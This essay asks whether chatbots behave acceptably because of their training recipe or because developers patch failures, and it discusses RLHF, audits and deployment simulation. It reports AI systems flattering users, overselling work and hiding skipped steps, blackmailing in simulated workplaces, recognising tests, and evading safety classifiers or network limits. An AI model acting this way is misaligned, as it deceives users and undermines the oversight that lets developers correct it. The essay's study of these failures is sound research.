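# Do chatbots behave well because of how they are trained or because their failures get patched? How to tell

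## The two explanations and what each claims

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. A company has trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of that further training has relied on ratings. People, or another model acting on their behalf, compare possible answers, and the company adjusts the chatbot towards the preferred ones. A well-known weakness of this method is that raters may prefer an answer because it is flattering or sounds confident, and the chatbot then learns to flatter and sound confident.

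Most deployed chatbots nevertheless behave acceptably most of the time, which is a little puzzling. Perhaps the training method works better than its weak point would suggest. Or perhaps the method is about as unreliable as it looks, and developers keep finding out what their released models do wrong and fixing it, either right away or in the next release. The patching explanation requires only that failures be survivable, meaning visible enough for someone to notice and mild enough that the company can fix them and carry on. Hardly anyone would deny that both happen, but it is unclear how much of the good behaviour would remain without one or the other.

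### How a developer makes an assistant

The developer first pretrains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue a legal brief or a forum argument equally well, and has no particular tendency to be helpful.

Developers next train the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes this step as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, some written by humans and some by existing models.

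Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the steps in a footnote. None of them involves a human conversing with the assistant. The fine-tuned model writes many responses to a stock of prepared prompts, and workers mark which responses are better. The company then trains a separate reward model, a modified copy of the fine-tuned model, to score the preferred responses higher than the others. Finally, it trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

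Left to itself, the assistant often finds ways to cheat the reward model, so developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model. Written out, the quantity they push up, averaged over prompts and answers, is

r(x, y) − β · log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the reward model's score; p and p₀ are the probabilities that the assistant and the fine-tuned model assign to that answer. The number β sets how closely the assistant must stay to the fine-tuned model. At zero only the score counts, and at a very high value the assistant keeps imitating the example answers.

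Newer training methods supplement or replace human ratings. A model can compare the answers (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, RLAIF), and the developer can give it written principles to judge by, as Anthropic does with the constitution it wrote for Claude. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the reward. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like it. According to Harms, human feedback now uses a small share of the computing, less than pretraining, AI feedback or checkable rewards.

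The term "RLHF" has become ambiguous. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites a distinction made by the researcher known as Davidad between a "vanilla" RLHF plan, roughly what went into ChatGPT, and a broader one in which RLHF is a building block for other methods. The training explanation is only worth discussing in a broad sense, so "training method" here means the whole general process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, including example answers, ratings, principles and reinforcement learning. It excludes any data that the developer added to fix one known failure.

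### Where ratings go wrong

Raters misjudge answers, and the reward model adds more error because it only approximates their judgments. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy" and says that optimising a proxy hard enough will make it stop tracking what it stands for.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) isolates the raters' part in this by comparing training on an ordinary, imperfect reward with training on a perfect one. In question answering, the perfect reward went only to correct answers, and in programming, only to programs that passed every unit test. Under the perfect reward, correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, the model learned to persuade. Approval rose much more, and so did the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that human evaluators accept.

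On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not depend on the quality of the explanation, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. A developer who wants a usable chatbot therefore has reason to keep rewarding approval in some form, even though the weakness of approval comes with it. However, both tasks have definite right answers that a person can miss, unlike many everyday requests, such as writing a cover letter. The experiment leaves open how much persuasion displaces quality on those requests.

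### How developers patch a failure

The quickest patch is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The edit can take effect within hours and doesn't change the model itself. Neither does a filter, which is a separate program that checks what the user typed or what the model wrote and can block it.

A deeper fix is to train the model on targeted data. The developer collects prompts that trigger the failure, pairs them with better answers or marks the bad answers down, and trains on the result, which changes the model's parameters. A rollback replaces the whole model with its predecessor. The slowest option is to leave the released model as it is and build the correction into the next one, where it is also hardest to spot from outside. OpenAI says that it made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the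 model's first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training and often with many minor adjustments that staff had tested separately and then combined. Such an update can include both a fix for a recent complaint and a general improvement under the same version name.

### Both explanations as counterfactuals

Each explanation is a claim about a hypothetical version of a real chatbot, built with the same recipe but without any failure-specific fixes. The fixes left out include inherited ones, which are corrections that reach a new model through older data, other models' outputs, published tests or experienced staff. The real chatbot's launch failure rate is how often it misbehaves in ordinary use soon after release, before anyone has fixed its own failures.

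According to the training explanation, this recipe-only chatbot would behave nearly as well as the real one. This is more plausible than the word "exploitable" suggests, because pretraining already supplies a detailed picture of what people regard as decent and useful. The example answers then teach the model to behave roughly as intended, and the penalty term keeps it from straying far from that. Developers also combine reward signals that fail in different ways, so that one can limit the errors of another. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding flattery in check until the faulty update weakened it. On everyday requests, raters mostly like what is good for the user, so mistaken ratings in unusual cases need not make the chatbot's ordinary behavior worse.

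According to the patching explanation, the recipe-only chatbot would misbehave often enough to embarrass its developer. Ordinary use is repetitive, so fixing the few hundred most common failures covers most conversations. Millions of users find these failures without being paid, and the fixes accumulate because the developer can carry old ones into each new training run. The ratings don't need to resist exploitation as long as someone notices the exploits in time.

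The reverse case keeps all the fixes and cuts the recipe to a minimum, say example answers alone. Some of the recipe has to stay because a system prompt does nothing useful for a model that has never learned to follow instructions. The resulting chatbot should be tolerable in ordinary use if patching is what matters, and poor if the recipe is.

With both comparisons in hand there are four chatbots to think about. The failure rates below are invented, to show how the accounting works:

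| | No failure-specific fixes | All fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal recipe | 20% | 10% |
| Full recipe | 2% | 1% |

The full recipe and the fixes together reduce failures by 19 points. The recipe accounts for 18 of those points if it is counted first, but only 9 if the fixes are counted first. Ratios do not depend on the order here, since the full recipe cuts failures tenfold and the fixes halve them whichever is added first. Real effects may not multiply this way. A filter might catch only failures that the full recipe also prevents. It would then look vital on the minimal model and useless on the finished one, and there would be no single correct way to split the credit.

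### When a fix becomes part of the recipe

OpenAI's faulty update shows why it can be hard to separate patches from changes in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users and fed their doubts and anger. OpenAI says it edited the system prompt late that Sunday night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Those were plainly patches. But the company also said it was adding tests for flattery to its launch process, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine "core training techniques" to steer the model away from flattery. Once a developer trains every later model with the refined techniques, they look like part of the standard training recipe.

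A usable rule is to classify a change relative to the behaviour one wants to explain. The change is a patch for the failure that prompted it, however deep in the training process it ends up. For every other behaviour, it counts as part of the recipe once the developer applies it by default to new models. Suppose OpenAI refines ChatGPT's training to reduce flattery. Patching would explain why later versions flatter less, but the recipe would explain any greater readiness to admit mistakes, if nobody had been trying to improve that.

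RLHF counts as recipe under this rule. Companies adopted it because raw models were unhelpful, but it was not a response to one particular failure of a product. The rule's weakness is that "failure" can be defined too broadly. If "the model was not good enough" counts as a failure, the whole history of chatbot training could count as patches. It seems best to go by how the developer described the problem at the time, and to accept that some cases will stay arguable.

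### The argument over the record

Much of the public argument about these matters concerns the far larger question of whether superintelligent AI would be safe. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog discussed that question in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger. He put the chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment by default at about 70%, assuming that developers do enough RLHF. One of his reasons is that training a model on text and rewarding it when it does things people like naturally produces a creature people like. He wrote that this has already happened, since existing models are "nice and friendly".

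Harms denies that chatbots behave well. He points to Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, to the flattering GPT‑4o, and to xAI's Grok. He expects more such failures because RLHF rewards what the rater wants to hear. If slaveholders had supplied the feedback, he says, the model would have learned to argue for slavery. He reports that Bentham's Bulldog partly conceded in conversation, agreeing that current models were not so much "nice" as lacking in agency, the capacity to pursue their own goals.

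His three cases are real failures of released products, and they refute the unqualified claim that chatbots have been friendly. They are weak evidence of how often a recipe goes wrong, because he chose notorious ones. They are also consistent with the patching explanation. In the GPT‑4o case at least, the recipe produced a bad model, users noticed, and the company withdrew it.

Harms also argues that Claude is probably the most visibly well-behaved model and that, when the details were still public, it used much less RLHF and more AI feedback than many earlier models. Even if that is still true, he is comparing one training method with another, so the argument attributes good behavior to training in either case. It also rests on one developer, which may patch failures more or less diligently than others.

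A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that Bentham's Bulldog had been using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and that no leading laboratory still used the plain version. These laboratories had moved to constitutional methods and to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. A critic therefore has to show that these newer methods fail. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog, found that 1a3orn was right and added a correction to his essay, though another commenter thought the original review was worded too inconsistently to support that broad reading. Sydney is thus poor evidence against later training recipes. But if developers changed their recipes because of failures like Sydney's, some of the improvement counts as patching under the rule above.

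Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led a team there, thinks people overrate RLHF's effect on a model's behaviour. Shortly after ChatGPT's success, he wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well and that other "hacky techniques" can do a lot to address obvious problems. He cited two OpenAI models, one tuned on example answers and the other with RLHF, whose results differed modestly in head-to-head comparisons. He attributed most of the gap between ChatGPT and older chatbots to stronger pretrained models and a better product.

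A commenter objected by pointing to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney with the next best thing to RLHF, and if so, that method produced a chatbot no company could sell. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft had not disclosed the process. A better point in the same discussion was that ratings may do little to improve a model's good answers but a good deal to help it avoid bad ones, which would hardly affect average scores on tame test questions. Whether or not these objections hold, Christiano's main claim shifts credit from one part of training, ratings, to another, example answers. If he is right, it matters less than the puzzle suggests that ratings can be exploited, because ratings never produced most of the good behavior. Only his remark about hacky techniques supports the patching explanation.

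Scott Alexander gave the patching explanation its most vivid early statement in 2022, when he described ChatGPT's first weeks on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his account, testers ask the model awkward questions, and training punishes the wrong answers and rewards the right ones. Some of this carries over to similar questions. But when Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to train a story-writing model not to produce violent scenes, it had to find and punish six thousand bad responses to halve their rate. Alexander supposed that another six thousand might halve it again, without ever reaching zero. On that assumption, sixty thousand examples would cut the rate to about a thousandth of its original level, which is very good for a consumer product but still far from zero failures. He guessed that OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public partly so that users would find the failures,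 and he expected the approach to work for its next few products. He also warned that careless corrections keep replacing one fault with another, since punishing unhelpful answers encourages false ones and punishing false ones encourages offensive ones. In his view, the approach stops working once a single failure would be disastrous, or once a model behaves well only while someone is watching.

The punishing and rewarding that Alexander describes is RLHF. A developer can use it to apply the general recipe one month and a patch the next, so knowing which technique the developer used isn't enough to tell the two apart. They differ in why the developer chose the training examples.

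John Wentworth challenges an assumption both explanations share, that people can see the failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he grants that trying a design, watching it go wrong and fixing it works in most fields. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the dashboard clears, and customers are no better off. He argues that RLHF likewise fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see, because training selects for whatever raters systematically overlook. He thinks this applies even to weak models.

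The GPT‑4o affair counts somewhat against the strongest form of Wentworth's argument, since ratings had helped to produce the fault and OpenAI still recognised it within days. Wentworth could fairly answer that a fault which annoys many users was bound to be noticed. His argument is stronger for faults that please people or take years to show. If there are many of those, chatbots' behaviour seems "acceptable" partly because nobody has noticed the faults yet, and to that extent neither good training nor diligent patching is the reason.

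### Which behaviour counts as acceptable

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, disputes the premise that chatbots behave well. He reports that the models he works with oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He also reports that on very difficult tasks that run for a long time without supervision, they quite often cheat and don't make the cheating clear. His evidence is mostly his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published result and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and left this out of its write-up. When asked directly whether it has followed all the instructions, the model typically answers right away that it has not.

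This is one experienced user's testimony about two models, and Greenblatt is careful not to generalize too far from it. He uses AI on harder and less checkable work than most people do, often with no human in the loop, and he expects the trouble to be rarer for someone who works closely with a model on standard programming. He attributes the behaviour mainly to bad incentives in training, where graders of hard-to-check work reward whatever looks finished. This is another case of the exploitable-ratings problem, and here the recipe has evidently not contained it. He also suspects that Anthropic's published assessments are more favourable than his experience partly because the company has overfitted to its own metrics.

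Here, a chatbot's behavior is therefore "acceptable" if, in ordinary use, it does roughly what the user asked and rarely deceives, abuses or endangers anyone. Ordinary use means questions, advice, drafting and everyday coding, with a person reading the result. The definition does not cover long unsupervised projects that are hard to check, determined attempts to break a model's restrictions, or what a model would do if it had real power.

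Under either explanation, one would expect chatbots to behave well on work that people can easily check and worse elsewhere, because raters score such work soundly and users notice its failures and complain. Greenblatt's own forecast leans towards patching. He gives about a 70% chance that, within a year, the problems he describes will be greatly reduced, and about a 45% chance that they will all but disappear, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his are for current ones. He expects the versions that are easy to notice and measure to go first, and doubts that commercial pressure alone will deal with the rest.

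## What each explanation predicts, and why improvement over time does not decide between them

Both explanations predict that chatbots will improve over the years, one because training methods get better and the other because patches accumulate. A falling failure rate is therefore weak evidence for either. The explanations differ more on where good behaviour should appear early and where it should be missing.

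| Observation | If the recipe does most of the work | If patching does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at launch | Low, even for kinds of failure that no earlier release showed | Low for failures seen in earlier releases, high for new kinds |
| Change after launch | Small | A clear fall, in steps that follow particular fixes |
| First releases | About as good as an experienced developer's model with a similar recipe | Clearly worse, then catching up over the next few releases |
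| Frozen weights | Behaviour stays acceptable as people bring new requests | Failures found after release remain, while the live service sheds them |
| Held-out tests | Improvement carries over to situations unlike any that prompted a fix | Improvement stays close to the known failures |

The overall failure rate at launch is probably the least helpful of these, and it is hard to measure anyway. A later release already includes the fixes made to earlier ones, so both explanations predict a low rate. The rate becomes informative only if someone can separate the failures that earlier users had already encountered from those that nobody had.

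### How much an observation counts

An observation supports one explanation over the other only if it was more probable under that explanation. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the training recipe accounts for most of the good behavior, divided by its probability if patching does. Multiplying the earlier odds in favor of the training recipe by this ratio gives the new odds.

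Some invented numbers illustrate why improvement over time does not decide between the explanations. If a two-year fall in failure rates had a 90% probability under the training explanation and 85% under the patching one, observing it would shift even odds only to about 1.06 to one in favor of training. If a new developer's first model, with frozen weights, had a 60% probability of behaving well in ordinary use under the training explanation and 20% under the patching one, observing good behavior would shift even odds to three to one in favor of training.

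You can multiply the ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent, assuming the explanation is true, and two charts of the same dozen models are not independent. The probabilities are also judgment calls. Someone who favors the patching explanation can account for any rate at launch by assuming enough inherited fixes, so it matters that they say beforehand how large they think those fixes are.

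### Choosing models that rule out some patching

Outsiders can't stop a developer from patching, but they can choose models for which some kinds of patching were impossible. A model with frozen weights can't have been fixed after publication, and a developer's first release can't include the developer's own fixes for problems found in an earlier one.

| | Live service | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
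| First release | Excludes fixes from the developer's own earlier releases; fixes after launch remain | Excludes both |
| Later release | Excludes neither | Excludes fixes after launch; fixes from earlier releases remain |

Comparing the live service with an unmodified copy of the same release isolates the effect of fixes made after launch fairly well. That effect is harder to isolate when comparing a first release with a later one, because the later one usually also has a newer training recipe and a stronger pretrained model.

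Even a first release with frozen weights can contain fixes inherited from other companies and fixes, possibly large ones, that the developer made before launch. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, and that most of this was gone by release.

### The age-period-cohort problem

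Suppose one has failure rates for many releases, each measured several times. A natural model writes the logarithm of the failure rate F as a sum of three effects:

log F = μ + q(c) + g(a) + h(t)

Here μ is a constant, c is the launch date, t is the date of the measurement, and a is the release's age on that date. The effect q is the quality of the release. The effect g covers whatever happens to a release as it ages, including fixes and users' discovery of its weak spots. The effect h covers what changes for every chatbot at once: what people ask, which attacks are circulating, and how strictly graders judge.

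The difficulty is that the calendar date always equals the launch date plus the age. If the three effects are straight lines with slopes γ, α and π, then

log F = μ + γc + αa + πt = μ + (γ + π)c + (α + π)a

The data determine only the two sums in brackets. Adding any number to both γ and α and subtracting it from π gives the same failure rates, so collecting more measurements of the same kind doesn't help.

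Sociologists and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem and have long struggled with it, with birth years in place of launch dates. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, found that hundreds of studies had produced little agreement on a solution. By far the most common approach, they write, is to leave out one or more of the three variables, which amounts to assuming that the omitted variables have no effect. Anyone who plots scores against launch date alone is assuming this about the other two variables.

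Simpler study designs have the same problem. Following one release as it ages gives α + π. Testing many releases at the same time gives γ − α, because the oldest releases have also been in service longest. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) used the second design and found that newer models broke safety rules less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.40 among proprietary models and −0.46 among open-weight ones. Fixes after launch can't explain the open-weight result if the weights didn't change, but fixes inherited from earlier models still can.

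The problem affects only straight-line trends, so the data can still reveal a sudden drop in a particular month. Fosse and Winship recommend setting bounds from modest assumptions. For example, if releases never get worse merely by ageing, α is zero or negative and γ can be no larger than the first bracketed sum minus the second, so release quality must be improving at least that fast.

A third option is to measure the mechanisms that produce the change. Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, showed that specifying how age, period and cohort affect an outcome can separate their effects. Measuring every mechanism through which just one of them acts can be enough. For chatbots, the obvious data to use would be a dated record of every fix made to each release and its effect.

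However, none of this splits the release-quality term, γ, into its two possible sources. A release can improve on its predecessor through a better training recipe or through inherited fixes, and γ includes both.

### Two stories with the same figures

In this invented example, a developer launches release A in month 0, B in month 6 and C in month 12, and measures how often each fails in live use.

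| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| B | | 4% | 4% |
| C | | | 2% |

In the training-only scenario, each new training recipe halves the failure rate. The developer never patches anything, and users keep making the same kinds of requests.

In the pure patching scenario, the training recipe never changes. People learn new attacks, which would double the failure rate every six months. Fixes after launch halve it over the same period, so each release's observed failure rate stays flat. The developer carries those fixes into the next release and adds others that had to wait for retraining, which halve the rate again. Under the conditions release B faces, an unpatched release A would fail 16% of the time. The carried-over fixes reduce that to 8%, and the additional fixes reduce it to 4%.

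Measured in doublings per six months, the slopes (γ, α, π) are (−1, 0, 0) in the training story and (−2, −1, +1) in the patching story. In both stories, the bracketed sums are γ + π = −1 and α + π = 0.

Testing an untouched copy of A would distinguish the two explanations. On the requests that users send in month 12, the copy would fail 8% of the time if the training explanation is true and 32% if the patching explanation is true. Another way is to save the requests from month 0 and give them to the live version of A in month 12, with the same grading. It would fail on 8% of them under the training explanation and 2% under the patching explanation.

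A third possibility is that use never got harsher and the developer saved all its fixes for the next release. The untouched copy of A would then stay at 8%, just as in the training explanation. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would have to retrain B without the data aimed at A's failures. If B went back to 8%, that would show the fixes caused its improvement. An outsider usually can't do this with a commercial model and has to rely on held-out tests instead.

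### Falling scores in automated audits

Leike's post of January 2026 includes a chart of misalignment scores from automated audits. In these audits, one model sends prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour from the tested model, such as a claim that it is about to be shut down, and another model rates the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

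Patching plays a visible part in Leike's own account of the improvement. Anthropic found that models in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail and similar harm, which it calls agentic misalignment. Its researchers then made example answers, reinforcement-learning prompts and reward-model data aimed at the problem, and the rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. They also found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of being tested, and the final model was less suspicious and less misaligned. The first change is plainly a patch, and the second looks like one. But the audits cover much more than blackmail, and Leike doesn't say how much of the overall improvement came from either change.

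The measuring tool has also changed. On the day of Leike's post, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a new version of its audit tool, with 70 new scenarios and changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* notes that in epidemiology, changes in how researchers define or collect an outcome can produce period effects. Anyone who plots scores from both versions as a single trend risks mistaking a change in the tool for a change in the models.

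*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), published by OpenAI, avoided that problem. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 prompts, from public conversations in 2023 and 2024, to 15 models from four companies, and one model judged all the answers. Eleven of the models also appear in Leike's chart, and the two rankings agree almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973. So the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both measures may largely reflect general quality, such as fewer invented facts. Under either explanation, newer models should do better on old, ordinary prompts, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

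The trend continued with Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, which Anthropic calls its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Yet in internal use, the two models attempted to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access, at a comparable rate, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. So a model can score better on the audit without improving on every measure of real behaviour.

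Held-out tests are more informative. After reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored a broader range of simulated deployments and still found concerning behaviour. This result is somewhat more likely if the earlier fixes were narrow. But the researchers were looking for failures, and a persistent search will find some in any imperfect model. Comparing failure rates with and without the fix on a random sample of new scenarios would give much stronger evidence.

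### Falling toxicity in real conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) studied more than two million conversations from six collections and concluded that assistants had become less toxic while users had not. Only one collection, WildChat, was large enough and covered enough time to show a trend. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations.

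Toxicity fell in a single step, which Creo and colleagues date to June 2023. They measure the fall with Cliff's delta, which compares randomly drawn pairs of answers, one from before and one from after. A value of −0.217 means that the earlier answer is more toxic about 22 percentage points more often than the reverse. Toxicity changed little in the other months, apart from a small rise at the end.

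A sudden drop like this is much easier to interpret than a steady decline, because the age-period-cohort problem doesn't apply to it. Users' own toxicity stayed about the same, so gentler users are an unlikely cause. Both groups of researchers attribute the drop to a model update, which Zhao and colleagues date to 27 June. That date fits well with a drop between June and July, but only loosely with a drop in June, since the update could have affected just the last few days of that month.

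However, the mix of models changed at the same time, which could explain some of the drop. Zhao and colleagues suspended WildChat's GPT-4 service for budget reasons, so it received no traffic from July to October 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool classed about 89% of the toxic user messages as sexual, so the trend may largely reflect how willing the models were to write erotica rather than toxicity in general.

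Even if the update caused the whole drop, this wouldn't show what kind of change it was. OpenAI could have improved its general training recipe, or trained the model against this specific sort of output after seeing it in use. A sudden drop after an update fits a targeted fix slightly better, but a new recipe would also take effect all at once. Researchers also can't simply extend the series. The largest public release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that it contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic.

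### Eight multimodal releases and the trouble with refusals

The third trend partly goes in the opposite direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models that accept both text and images, using the same 726 prompts each time. The prompts were written by 26 professional red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that worked.

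| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's later models scored as less safe, but they also refused much less often, and a refusal counts as harmless on Ford and colleagues' scale. If a model refuses a share r of the prompts and gives a harmful answer to a share h of the rest, its overall harm rate is (1 − r) × h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model refuses 80% of the prompts and gives harmful answers to half of the rest, for a harm rate of 10%. A newer model that refuses only 50% and gives harmful answers to 40% of the rest has a harm rate of 20%, twice as high, even though a smaller share of its answers are harmful.

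A patch might have caused the drop in refusals, if users had complained about needless ones. In that case a fix for one fault raised the score for another. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful would not solve this. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models, found that doing so overstates harm at least twofold.

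The annotators also changed, from 17 in Ford and colleagues' first round to 12 in the second. Their statistical model allows for differences between individual annotators, but the raw rates in the table do not. Reusing the same prompts controls for one part of the calendar effect, but not for the change in annotators.

Other comparisons found regressions that are hard to attribute to refusals or graders. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of four judges. Misalignment fell in five families and rose in four, most clearly in Grok, by about 23 percentage points, and GPT, by about 15. The scenarios were agent tasks rather than ordinary chat. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of generated code, found that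 comparing only the first and newest versions can hide a setback in between.

Such reversals are hard to reconcile with the view that training recipes improve steadily or the view that fixes only accumulate. They would help decide between the two explanations if we knew which failures had returned. The return of a single old failure suggests that the developer lost a fix between versions, while a rise across many unrelated failures suggests that the recipe is responsible.

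### When a better recipe makes patches work better

So far the training recipe and the fixes have been treated as having separate effects, but the recipe may make the fixes more effective. A model with a good general grasp of what its developer wants might learn to correct a whole class of failures from a hundred examples, while a cruder model would learn little beyond those examples.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an older recipe gives a 20% failure rate and a set of fixes lowers it to 16%. A newer recipe gives 10%, and the same fixes lower it to 2%. The fixes alone cut failures by a factor of 1.25 with the older recipe, and the newer recipe alone cuts them by a factor of 2. Multiplying these gives 2.5, but the newer recipe and the fixes together cut failures by a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 4 comes from combining them.

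Each explanation then looks right by its own test. Removing the fixes from the newer model raises its failure rate from 2% to 10%, and going back to the older recipe while keeping the fixes raises it to 16%, so both the fixes and the newer recipe seem indispensable. A likelihood ratio that compares "mostly training" with "mostly patching" leaves out the combination that is actually at work, which needs a third hypothesis. Interactions also make the statistical problem worse because, as Fosse and Winship note, each one added to the statistical model adds another quantity that the data cannot determine.

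Two cases hint at this. Redwood Research needed thousands of corrections just to halve its story-writing model's failure rate, while Leike describes simple interventions that nearly eliminated agentic misalignment in Anthropic's later models. The cases differ in the task and in how hard the testers looked for remaining failures, so the contrast proves little. A proper test would apply the same fix to models built with an older and a newer recipe and compare how far each failure rate fell. The experimenter would need to control how those models were trained.

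## Measuring how often a new release fails in ordinary use

To measure how often a new release fails in ordinary use, evaluators have to grade its answers in a random sample of ordinary conversations. Most published safety scores use other kinds of samples. OpenAI tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations it chose because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts in that set and 16.9% of the violence prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) also graded OpenAI's real traffic. They found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers and disallowed violence in 13.7. The hard prompts overstate the harassment rate about 330-fold and the violence rate about 1,200-fold, so no single correction would turn such scores into a launch failure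 rate.

Hard prompts also tend to favour newer models. A model trained against the failures in the set will score well on it, however it behaves elsewhere. Even without such training, a newer model should score somewhat better than the one whose failures filled the set, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and some of those failures happened by chance. Small sets can also make a newer model look worse than it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the score on hate prompts dropped from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

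Another problem with invented test scenarios is that models recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, both its training and its fixes would look more effective than they are.

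### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues instead propose deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model (X) answers messages that real users sent to an earlier model (Y). The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
2. X writes the next answer. The simulation stops there, because in early experiments further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.
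3. An automated audit searches X's answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, fix the grading instructions for every category, and count. The share of answers that fall into a category is r(X→Y), where the arrow runs from the model that writes the answers to the model that supplied the conversations. It serves as the forecast of r(X), the rate once X is in public use.
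5. After the release, they apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

For hate, for example, r(5.4→5.2) was 25.1 per 100,000 answers, and r(5.4) turned out to be 39.0.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished unfinished work. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

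The GPT-5.4 sample covers days 7 to 21 after release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT‑4o update within a week, so a sample from the same period would have missed that episode entirely. None of the 20 categories specifically covers flattery, though reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence come close. A low rate across these categories therefore doesn't rule out flattery, the best-known failure linked to exploitable ratings.

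### Rates for four releases

The table shows the rates per 100,000 answers in real use for four of the content categories. Non-violent wrongdoing means helping with crimes that involve no physical violence.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
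| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

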